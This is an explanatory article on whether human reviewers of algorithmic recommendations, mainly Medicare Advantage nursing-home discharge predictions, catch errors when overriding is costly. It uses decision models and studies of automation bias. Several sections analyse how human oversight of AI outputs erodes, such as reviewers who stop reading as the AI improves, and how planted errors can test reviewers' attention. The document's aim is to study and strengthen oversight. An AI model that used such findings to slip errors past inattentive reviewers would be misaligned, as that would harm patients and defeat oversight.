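# Is human review a safeguard when overriding an algorithm is costly?

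## What human review is supposed to do

In human review, a person (the reviewer) accepts or rejects a computer program's proposal before it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers and public offices use it where software produces a score, a date, a warning flag or a draft refusal. Such an output counts as a recommendation as long as the reviewer is formally free to reject it. Institutions commonly present the reviewer as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Health insurance in the United States is an unusually well-documented test of that idea.

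Frances Walter was 85 and lived alone in Wisconsin when she shattered her shoulder. She went to a nursing home to recover, and an algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, in June 2019, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes from that month showed that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money, while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. The account comes from Ross and Herman's *Finalist* (2023), a series of investigations for the health news outlet STAT.

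Two days before the denial, a physician at naviHealth, the contractor that managed nursing home care for Walter's insurer, reviewed her case and wrote that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6-day estimate in support. naviHealth told the reporters that its tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020, said that medical directors make the denials and apply Medicare's criteria. The records do not show why the physician's conclusion matched the estimate. The physician may have agreed with it on the merits, may have relied on it without much checking, or may have had something to lose by disagreeing. The last possibility raises the general question of whether a reviewer protects anyone when disagreeing with the software takes time and effort or puts the reviewer's performance rating, legal safety or job at risk.

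### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meant to catch errors in the software's estimates for individual patients. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and looks for similar people among 6 million past patients. Such an estimate can be good on average and still be badly wrong for one person. It can also go out of date, since a patient may catch pneumonia in the second week. A person who sees the whole case should notice both problems. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how the company applied it.

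The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has since included a version of this argument in its guidance. The nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL quotes the passage in *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but it cannot end care based on the prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient before the termination notice goes out.

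The reassessment can catch errors only if the reviewer has four things. One is information that the software lacks, which in practice comes from reading the notes. When naviHealth case managers complained that a physician kept rejecting their advice to continue care, a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company trains its physicians to read every document and had not known of the complaint.

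Reviewers also need enough time to read. One naviHealth case manager had 27 patients on the list when Ross and Herman visited, and had recently had 40 in a week. The case manager said it was impossible to process everything correctly with that many patients.

The reviewer also needs the authority to override the algorithm. At naviHealth, case managers spoke with patients and assembled the records, but they could only advise, and a physician made the final decision. In 2021, staff in at least two states noticed physicians ending payment for patients whom the case managers had marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. An arrangement like this can leave the decision to someone who lacks the case manager's knowledge of the patient.

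The remaining requirement is that reviewers face no penalty for departing from the recommendation. Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing a length-of-stay target tied to the algorithm, while UnitedHealth said it weighs many factors when judging performance. Some laws address reviewers' pay. The District of Columbia's code bars physicians who review requests for care from receiving a financial incentive based on the number of denials. The same provision lets the reviewing company set "medically appropriate performance standards", so how much protection it offers depends a good deal on what those standards measure.

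Unlike reviewers who lack the notes, the time or the authority to correct an error, reviewers who face a penalty for correcting it can still do so. Some will, but fewer than if there were no penalty.

### Four possible outcomes

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from a recommendation. A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can follow or override it, so there are four possible results.

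| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct result, which the software would have reached alone | The reviewer introduces an error |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | The error reaches the person | The reviewer prevents an error |

Human review protects people only when the reviewer overrides a wrong recommendation, and it adds an error when the reviewer overrides a right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones prevents 50 errors and adds 45, which reduces the total from 100 to 95. If the same reviewer overrides 10 percent of the right ones, the total rises to 140, which is worse than using the software alone.

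Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. This condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves. If 1 percent of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides half of those, review reduces errors only if the reviewer also overrides fewer than about one in 200 of the right ones.

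The formula simplifies by counting all errors equally. A needless week in a nursing home wastes money and keeps a patient from home, but a discharge that comes too early can put the patient in danger. The formula also assumes that someone can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. A proposed end date for a nursing home stay is right if, on that day, the individual patient no longer needs the level of care that Medicare covers, regardless of what the average patient needs.

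A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation because of automation bias or because of a high override cost. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, even when following it brings no reward. A reviewer with this bias may never notice the error, and training might help. Override cost is whatever the reviewer loses by departing from the recommendation, apart from the consequences for the person whose case it is. A reviewer who faces a high override cost may notice the error and still let it stand, and training would do little to change that.

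If either pressure is strong enough, the recommendation settles the outcome in practice, even though a person formally decides. Frequent agreement between reviewers and the software is weak evidence of this, because reviewers would also agree often with very accurate software. Cases where the recommendation was wrong are more informative.

### How an American insurer reviews care

Utilization review is an insurer's check, before or during treatment, on whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. It matters a great deal in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Many Medicare patients need nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, such care followed about 41 percent of hospital discharges in 2023, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission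 that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Much of it takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy.

The first check is prior authorization, in which the patient's doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before care begins. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024. In 2026, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require approval for a skilled nursing facility stay. Traditional Medicare rarely requires it.

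Approval for admission to a nursing home doesn't settle how long the patient can stay. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, as long as the patient still needs skilled care. A Medicare Advantage insurer, or a contractor such as naviHealth, monitors the patient and reviews whether that need continues. The case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, gathers the records, runs the algorithm, and either argues for more days or recommends a denial. The file then goes to a medical director, the physician who signs denials made on medical grounds.

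Company practice allows only physicians to deny care, but federal law is somewhat less strict. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with sufficient expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Under the same regulation, cutting short a course of treatment that the insurer had already approved counts as a decision. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each insurer to employ a physician as medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of its decisions. The expert review requirement applies only to denials, so it is fairly clearly meant to have a qualified person prevent wrongful refusals of care.

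A patient who disagrees can appeal. Medicare's guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans* describes five levels, and CMS's *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)* charts the time limits. The dollar minimums below are for 2026.

| Level | Who decides | Time limit for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer, for a second time | 30 days for care not yet received, 60 days for payment, 72 hours if urgent |
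| 2 | An independent review entity | The same |
| 3 | An administrative law judge or attorney adjudicator, if at least $200 is at stake | None in statute |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | None in statute |
| 5 | A federal district court, if at least $1,960 is at stake | None on the chart |

If the insurer upholds its own denial at the first level, the case moves to the second automatically. After that, the patient has to request each further review. The third and fourth levels have no deadlines, which helps explain how a dispute over a few weeks of care can continue for a year after the care ends.

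A patient whose stay is about to end has a faster route. CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* explains that a timely request skips the insurer and goes directly to an independent organization. Under Medicare's guide *Fast appeals*, the patient should get a notice at least two days before coverage ends and must respond by noon on the day before it ends. If coverage stops on a Thursday, the notice may arrive on Tuesday, and the patient has until noon on Wednesday to respond. Since January 2025, Medicare Advantage patients who miss that deadline have had additional fast-track rights, according to *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*.

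The independent organization then assesses whether the patient's current condition calls for daily skilled nursing or therapy, according to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra Health, one such organization. The organization rules by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. A patient who stays and loses the appeal may have to pay for every day after the coverage end date.

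Appeals do not always favour the patient. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a UnitedHealthcare member who lost two appeals and then a third before an administrative law judge, although the insurer sent nobody to the hearing. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and providers appealed only 18 percent of the refused nursing facility admissions it examined, so the insurer's own reviewer was the last check on the rest.

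### Why insurers want shorter stays

Medicare pays these insurers per member, and MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) explains the calculation. Each insurer bids the monthly amount it would charge to cover an average member, including administrative costs and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark, which the law ties to what traditional Medicare spends per person in the same county. If the bid is lower, the insurer receives its bid plus a rebate of 50 to 70 percent of the difference, and it must spend the rebate on extra benefits for members. Medicare adjusts the payment for each member's age, diagnoses and other characteristics. These payments came to $494 billion in 2024.

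The monthly payment to the insurer does not rise when a member spends another week in a nursing home, so the insurer pays for that week and keeps the difference if the member goes home earlier. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to a MedPAC figure cited by KFF. Lower spending also lets an insurer bid lower the next year and offer more generous extra benefits, which attract members.

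The incentive to deny care has limits. The insurer also has to cover hospital care, so a discharge that ends in a readmission can cost it more than it saved. Ross and Herman note that the government caps the profit a Medicare Advantage insurer can keep, though a company that also owns clinics and care providers can pay those subsidiaries, whose profits aren't capped. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) still treats the incentive as a "central concern" about this payment model in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*.

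Insurers answer that some of the care is unnecessary, and they have a reasonable case. Ross and Herman, whose reporting is highly critical of naviHealth, write that for decades nursing homes earned large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never received. Most patients would also rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. naviHealth appealed to this preference in a news release, quoted in KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*, which said its predictions give patients "more days at home" and cut costs.

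Payment in traditional Medicare creates the opposite incentive. MedPAC (2025) calculated that freestanding skilled nursing facilities made a marginal profit of 31 percent on traditional Medicare patients in 2023, so a facility with empty beds has a reason to treat more of them. A nursing home's opinion that a patient needs another week therefore deserves checking too, and an insurer that checked nothing would pay for some care that doesn't help patients.

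## How a cost changes the decision to override

An insurer's interest in shorter stays affects a patient only if a reviewer signs the denial, so the outcome depends partly on what the reviewer stands to lose by signing or refusing. Suppose the algorithm recommends ending payment for a nursing home stay on Thursday, and let *p* now be the reviewer's own estimate of the probability that this recommendation is wrong. The reviewer feels a loss of *L*₁ after letting a wrong recommendation stand and *L*₀ after overriding a right one. The reviewer also bears the override cost, now written *c*, whether or not the override is correct.

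A reviewer who follows the recommendation expects to lose *pL*₁. A reviewer who overrides it expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*₀ + *c*. Overriding is better for the reviewer when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*L*₀ + *c*) / (*L*₀ + *L*₁)

If overriding has no cost and both errors feel equally bad, the threshold is one half, so the reviewer overrides any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. The threshold rises with *c* and reaches 1 when *c* equals *L*₁. If *c* is at least *L*₁, the reviewer follows even a recommendation that is certainly wrong.

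### A worked example

In an invented example, *L*₀ and *L*₁ both equal 1. A reviewer has read 100 files, and the reviewer's estimates are accurate.

| Cases | *p* after reading | Wrong recommendations | Errors if the reviewer follows all | Errors if the reviewer overrides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

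Without any review, there are 24 errors. When *c* is 0, the threshold is 0.5 and the reviewer overrides the last 20 cases, which leaves 14 errors. When *c* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.8 and the reviewer overrides only the ten cases at 0.9, which leaves 16 errors. Halving the number of overrides adds only two errors because the reviewer gives up the doubtful cases first. Overriding the ten cases at 0.6 would have prevented six errors and added four.

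This calculation assumes the reviewer already knows *p*. In practice, the reviewer has to read the file to learn *p*, and must decide whether to read it before knowing what it contains. A reviewer who reads no files knows only that 24 in 100 recommendations are wrong, so the best choice is to follow them all, at an expected loss of 0.24 per case. If overriding has no cost, reading reduces the loss to 0.14, so it is worth 0.10 per case. If *c* is 0.6, a reviewer who reads the files in 100 cases is left with 16 errors and overrides ten times, for a total loss of 16 + 10 × 0.6 = 22, or 0.22 per case. Reading is then worth only 0.02 per case.

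Suppose the effort of reading equals a loss of 0.05 per case. The reviewer reads the files when overriding is free but stops when *c* is 0.6, so all 24 errors stand, including nine that would have been fairly obvious from the files.

Reading a file benefits the reviewer only if it leads to an override. The override cost reduces the gain from each override but not the effort of reading, so even a moderate cost can make reading not worthwhile. In this example, that happens when *c* passes 0.3. There are 14 errors when *c* is below 0.2, 16 when it is between 0.2 and 0.3, and 24 when it is above 0.3. Just above 0.3, a reviewer who already knew what was in the files would still override the ten clearest cases. An office that raised the cost in small steps might therefore see little harm until a reviewer stopped reading. Across many reviewers, who differ in how fast they read and how much they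 mind an error, errors would probably rise more gradually.

The collapse also depends on the reviewer being unable to spot suspicious files at a glance. If a quick look at the diagnosis identified the 20 worst cases, the reviewer could read only those, and reading would remain worthwhile at a much higher override cost.

### A charge for every override, or only for bad ones

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who receives a recommendation to take either a safe or a risky action, such as a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. The judge and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks. In an extension of the model, any departure from the recommendation carries a flat cost, which leads to the threshold rule derived above. McLaughlin and Spiess note that such a decision-maker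 may follow advice that is certain to be wrong. They find this less realistic for judges and doctors, but think it fits a setting where the system's designer imposes a cost for deviation regardless of the outcome.

In the main model, a reviewer incurs an extra loss *d* only when an override turns out to be a mistake. The threshold for overriding becomes (*L*₀ + *d*) / (*L*₀ + *L*₁ + *d*), which stays below 1, so a reviewer who is certain of an error still corrects it.

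The difference strongly affects whether the reviewer reads. In the worked example with *d* = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.62, so the reviewer overrides the same ten cases as under a flat cost of 0.6. Only one of those ten overrides is a mistake, so the expected cost per override is 0.06 instead of 0.6. Reading is worth 0.074 per case, more than the effort of 0.05, so the reviewer keeps reading. The total is 16 errors, compared with 24 under the flat cost.

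McLaughlin and Spiess's main model also implies that a higher penalty makes people follow recommendations more often and makes decisions worse on average, because the decision-maker's private information has less influence. In some settings, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. This can happen when the penalty is very high and the software knows much less than the person, who then follows weak advice to avoid the penalty instead of using their own knowledge.

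The penalty can also come from people's own aversion to losses, which would remain if an employer removed a disciplinary rule. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behaviour follows if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and dislike losses relative to it more than they like equal gains. If such losses count double, a mistaken override feels twice as bad as the same mistake made without a recommendation.

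### When the recommendation takes the blame

A recommendation can also make it safer to agree. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models judges who care about the reputational damage from visible mistakes. A judge who releases a defendant without requiring money bail looks bad if the defendant is then arrested again. If a recommendation supported the release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The recommendation therefore lowers *L*₁, the loss the reviewer feels after following wrong advice. Reducing *L*₁ from 1 to 0.25 raises the threshold to 0.8 even with no override cost, the same threshold that an override cost of 0.6 produced.

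A June 2011 change in Kentucky law made it possible to test whether recommendations reduce the blame judges face for lenient mistakes. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when a court officer telephoned them about bail. The new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated. If recommendations mattered only because they convey information, judges who already knew the risk level should have decided as before. If recommendations also reduced blame, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants.

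Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, on both sides of the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent in the groups that received the recommendation. Part of that increase could have come from another provision of the law, which required judges to consider risk levels they could previously ignore. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and so attributed a 30 to 40 percent rise for defendants near the line to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges, even though judges learned almost nothing new from their risk levels.

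A judge could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk", so it is very unlikely that judges followed it to save effort. The results are strong evidence that a recommendation does more than inform. They are weaker evidence about blame, since the recommendation came from the state legislature. Some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature's preference deserved weight, which would have produced the same increase.

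### Effort when the software is usually right

Reviewers may stop checking even if nobody penalises disagreement. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either accept a program's answer or make the effort to work out their own. In this model, a fully informed, rational person accepts the program's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least the person's own chance minus a discount. The discount is the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are each 1 and the effort costs 0.2, the discount is 0.1, so a person who would be right 84 percent of the time accepts the answer of a program that is right 75 percent of the time.

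Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of pay on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each correct label. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for independent work, but only on photographs where the program's confidence was low.

| Payment | Share of program's labels accepted without independent work | Accuracy |
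|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the program was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Bonuses of a few pence changed how people worked far more than they changed accuracy. In the group with the fixed bonus, people often chose to label a photograph themselves and then entered the program's label anyway to collect the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on photographs that people tend to label better than the program. These results support the assumption that reviewers respond to payoffs, although labelling photographs for pence is very different from deciding whether to discharge a patient. They also show that a higher rate of independent work can be a poor measure of whether review has improved.

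More accurate software makes the problem harder, because reviewers have less reason to read each case. In the worked example, if better software moved half of the cases at 0.6 and half of those at 0.9 into the safest group, reading would be worth only 0.05 per case even if overriding cost nothing. That equals the effort of reading, so with any override cost the reviewer would stop reading.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker chooses how carefully to check an AI system's output. More effort raises the chance of catching an error, and the employer sees only whether the final answer is correct. Because effort changes the answer only when the AI was wrong, the expected reward for checking shrinks along with the AI's error rate. Under a simple payment per correct answer, the minimum pay needed to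 sustain a given level of effort is inversely proportional to the error rate, so reducing errors from one in ten to one in a hundred raises that minimum tenfold. The same is true if the employer pays only for correct answers on a random sample of the tasks. More complicated schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy, also require pay that grows without limit as errors become rarer.

One proposed remedy is for the employer to plant errors and pay the worker a bonus for catching them. The worker's incentive to check then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how large the bonus is, so effort no longer falls as the AI improves. This works only if the worker cannot recognise the planted cases.

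The result builds on work by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, concludes that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, but a model of pay cannot measure how strong those norms are among nurses or physicians.

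The right to make the final decision helps only to a limited extent. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare two arrangements. In one, the person decides and uses the machine's answer as a fallback. In the other, the machine decides whenever it finds an answer, and the person's knowledge matters only when it does not. People put in at least as much effort when they hold the authority, because their findings are more likely to be used, but in both arrangements their effort falls as the machine improves.

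In a simple case of the model, the machine finds an answer 80 percent of the time, and its preferred option is worth half as much to the person as the person's own favourite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the person's effort is 0.6 with authority and 0.2 without it. If the person likes the machine's option as much as their own, effort is 0.2 either way. Having the final decision therefore gives a reviewer no extra reason to look further if they are content with whatever the software proposes.

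Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may prefer a less reliable machine in order to keep people working. Their basic model makes the favourable assumption that the machine either finds the right answer for the organisation or gives none. A tool that predicts a discharge date for every patient gives an answer even when it has little basis for one. If a high override cost means that the reviewer formally decides but rarely finds it worthwhile to disagree, the reviewer's incentive to investigate should be closer to that of a person working under a machine that decides.

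Employers choose how much careful review to pay for, and Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, give a reason they might choose less. They assume that AI makes satisfactory work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. This widens the gap in effort between the two, so the employer has to pay more to make careful work attractive. At some point it may be cheaper to redesign the job around satisfactory work at low pay, even if careful work would create more value overall. For review, this would mean a job in which a person checks that the file is complete and signs. The assumption about effort rests on studies of writing, customer support and similar tasks, so it is unclear whether it holds for medical review.

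### Reviewers who never learn how good the software is

In the worked example, the reviewer had accurate estimates of *p*. In practice, reviewers have to learn them from experience, which can mislead. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine over a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor starts out unsure whether the machine's judgement is better than their own. They find out whether a recommendation was right only if they act, because without a biopsy there is no result. They choose what seems best for each patient and never act just to learn about the machine.

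Suppose the machine is better than the supervisor but few patients have the disease. While the supervisor trusts the machine, they perform biopsies only when it recommends them. Because the disease is rare, many of those biopsies find nothing, and the supervisor's trust declines. The supervisor goes back to relying on their own judgement, sees that the machine would have done better in the cases they biopsy, and trusts it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

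When the machine is worse and the disease is common, many of its recommendations to operate are still right just because so many patients are ill, and the supervisor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better. The proofs also cover a supervisor who never overrides, as would happen if the cost of overriding were prohibitive. Regardless of the truth, that supervisor always ends up believing that the machine is better if the disease is common enough, and that it is worse if the disease is rare enough.

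Nursing home reviewers may have a similar blind spot. If an insurer continues to pay, the next week's notes show whether the patient still needed care. If it stops paying, the reviewer may hear nothing unless the patient appeals or returns to hospital. An override cost that leads reviewers to seldom override would then leave them with little evidence that any recommendation was wrong, which could gradually lower their estimates of *p*.

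### Objections to the model

The losses in the formula are those the reviewer feels, and the patient's losses can be very different. Suppose staying a week too long does a patient one unit of harm and losing care too early does five. In the worked example, the total harm is then 120 units without review, 76 with an override cost of 0.6 and a reviewer who still reads, and 50 with free overrides. Going from free overrides to a cost of 0.6 raises the number of errors only from 14 to 16, but it adds 26 units of harm because it replaces needless stays with premature endings. Even with free overrides, the harm is greater than it needs to be. A reviewer who weighed the errors as the patient does would also override the 20 cases at 0.3, which would reduce the total to 34.

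Professional conscience can work in the patient's favour. A nurse who has spoken to the family may feel five times as bad about wrongly ending care as about allowing a needless extra week of it. With *L*₁ at 5 and *c* at 0.6, the threshold is about 0.27. The nurse overrides 40 of the 100 cases, and reading is worth 0.62 per case, far more than the effort it takes. An override cost that ends review by an indifferent person barely affects this nurse. People who argue that professional reviewers will resist pressure are in effect claiming that *L*₁ is large compared with *c*, which is surely true of some reviewers.

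Conscience is a less reassuring safeguard where the staff who speak with patients can only advise the physician who decides, as at naviHealth. The feeling that would outweigh the cost of overriding may then be strongest in someone who cannot override. People with a strong conscience may also leave a job that punishes them for acting on it.

An override cost can also prevent errors. The worked example assumes that the reviewer judges each case accurately, and many people do not. Suppose only three of the ten recommendations that the reviewer gives a 0.6 chance of being wrong are in fact wrong. With free overrides the reviewer makes 17 errors, but a cost of 0.6 reduces this to 13 if the reviewer keeps reading. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a penalty can also improve decisions when the person weighs the two kinds of error differently from the designer. Overconfidence is a real concern, since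 Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a cost that discourages bad overrides also discourages reading, and the designer's priorities may be the wrong ones. An insurer, for example, saves money on shorter stays, so it is not a neutral judge of which overrides are excessive.

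### What could prove the model wrong

If an institution raises the override cost and leaves the software unchanged, overrides should fall most in doubtful cases, and the remaining ones should be right more often. In the worked example, 15 of 20 overrides are correct when overriding is free, and nine of ten are correct at a cost of 0.6. A high success rate among overrides therefore doesn't prove that review is working well, because it may reflect a high cost. If overrides fell just as much in clear cases as in doubtful ones, among reviewers who still read the files, the threshold would be a poor description of how they decide.

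Reviewers should also read less as the cost of overriding rises, and electronic records can show how long they keep a file open and which documents they look at. They should read less even when the recommendation is right, because they decide whether to read before they know that. If reviewers read just as much after a large increase in the cost, the part of the model that leads to collapse is wrong for them. Planted errors would be a more direct test, because a reviewer who has stopped reading will miss even the obvious ones.

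A researcher could also ask reviewers to record a confidential judgement of each recommendation before they decide whether to override it. If every override carries the same penalty, some reviewers will probably approve recommendations they have just marked as almost certainly wrong. This should happen much less if reviewers are penalised only for overrides that turn out badly.

Removing the cost should increase overrides, at least among reviewers who still believe the software makes mistakes. If overrides don't increase, something else is preventing them, such as automation bias or a lack of time or information. A fair test needs the cost to change while the software stays the same, since better software would also reduce overrides. Kentucky's law came close to providing such a test for recommendations, because it left the risk calculation unchanged and applied to only some defendants.

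## How advice changes judgement when disagreement is free

In most experiments on automated advice, clinicians lose nothing by rejecting it. Nobody counts their overrides or disciplines them for missing a target, so the override cost in the threshold model is zero. Clinicians in these experiments still often accept wrong advice, and any penalty from an employer would add to that tendency.

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software gave no prompt. Ending a nursing home stay on the proposed date, although the notes describe a patient who cannot stand, would be an error of commission. Overlooking a new infection because no alert appeared would be an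 error of omission.

### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they also saw a suggested category that the researchers had made up, but they believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the tool. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

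| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* specifies that the higher figures are for reading with correct advice, not for reading alone. If correct suggestions helped at all, wrong ones did less harm than the 60-point gap implies. The deference is still striking, because an inexperienced radiologist could have produced almost the same scores by copying four out of five suggestions, whatever the image showed.

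A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, provides the missing comparison by having nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but the difference among the inexperienced readers is large.

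Written advice can mislead physicians too. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. One group got the model's own suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors had to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

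In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered suggestions scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases in the altered group, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model. Half of the altered group's suggestions were also sound, so the effect on a physician who read a wrong one was probably larger than the average gap. The trial cannot show whether the AI training course helped, because every participant had taken it.

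In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) studied 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they won or lost ten points.

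Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16 percent. The true acceptance rate was probably a little higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. By the condition given earlier, reviewers with these rates reduce errors only if more than about a quarter of recommendations are wrong. If the software were wrong one time in ten, they would reject 50 wrong recommendations and about 148 correct ones in every thousand.

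On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, after adjustment for other factors, but this was often not enough to make them reject the advice. The result provides little evidence about how well nurses do their own jobs, because Choudhury and colleagues did not set out to test their ability to diagnose, and the participants came from a paid online panel whose members reported their own professions.

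### Missing what the software did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39 percent when they used the AI. With the AI, they also looked at those images fewer times and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

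Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers coped well when the AI flagged something harmless. A likely reason is that readers can check a false alarm by inspecting the flagged area, but when the AI fails to flag something, they can discover the mistake only by searching the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI.

Taib and colleagues tested only ten readers, on a set of examinations deliberately chosen to include many AI errors. Results from an actual screening programme are more reassuring. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per thousand compared with 1.76. Radiologists may still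 have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but the extra cancers found with its help outnumbered any missed this way.

An insurer's reviewer could easily make errors of omission, because the estimated discharge date does not change when a patient catches pneumonia, and only the notes mention the illness.

### Why people go along with it

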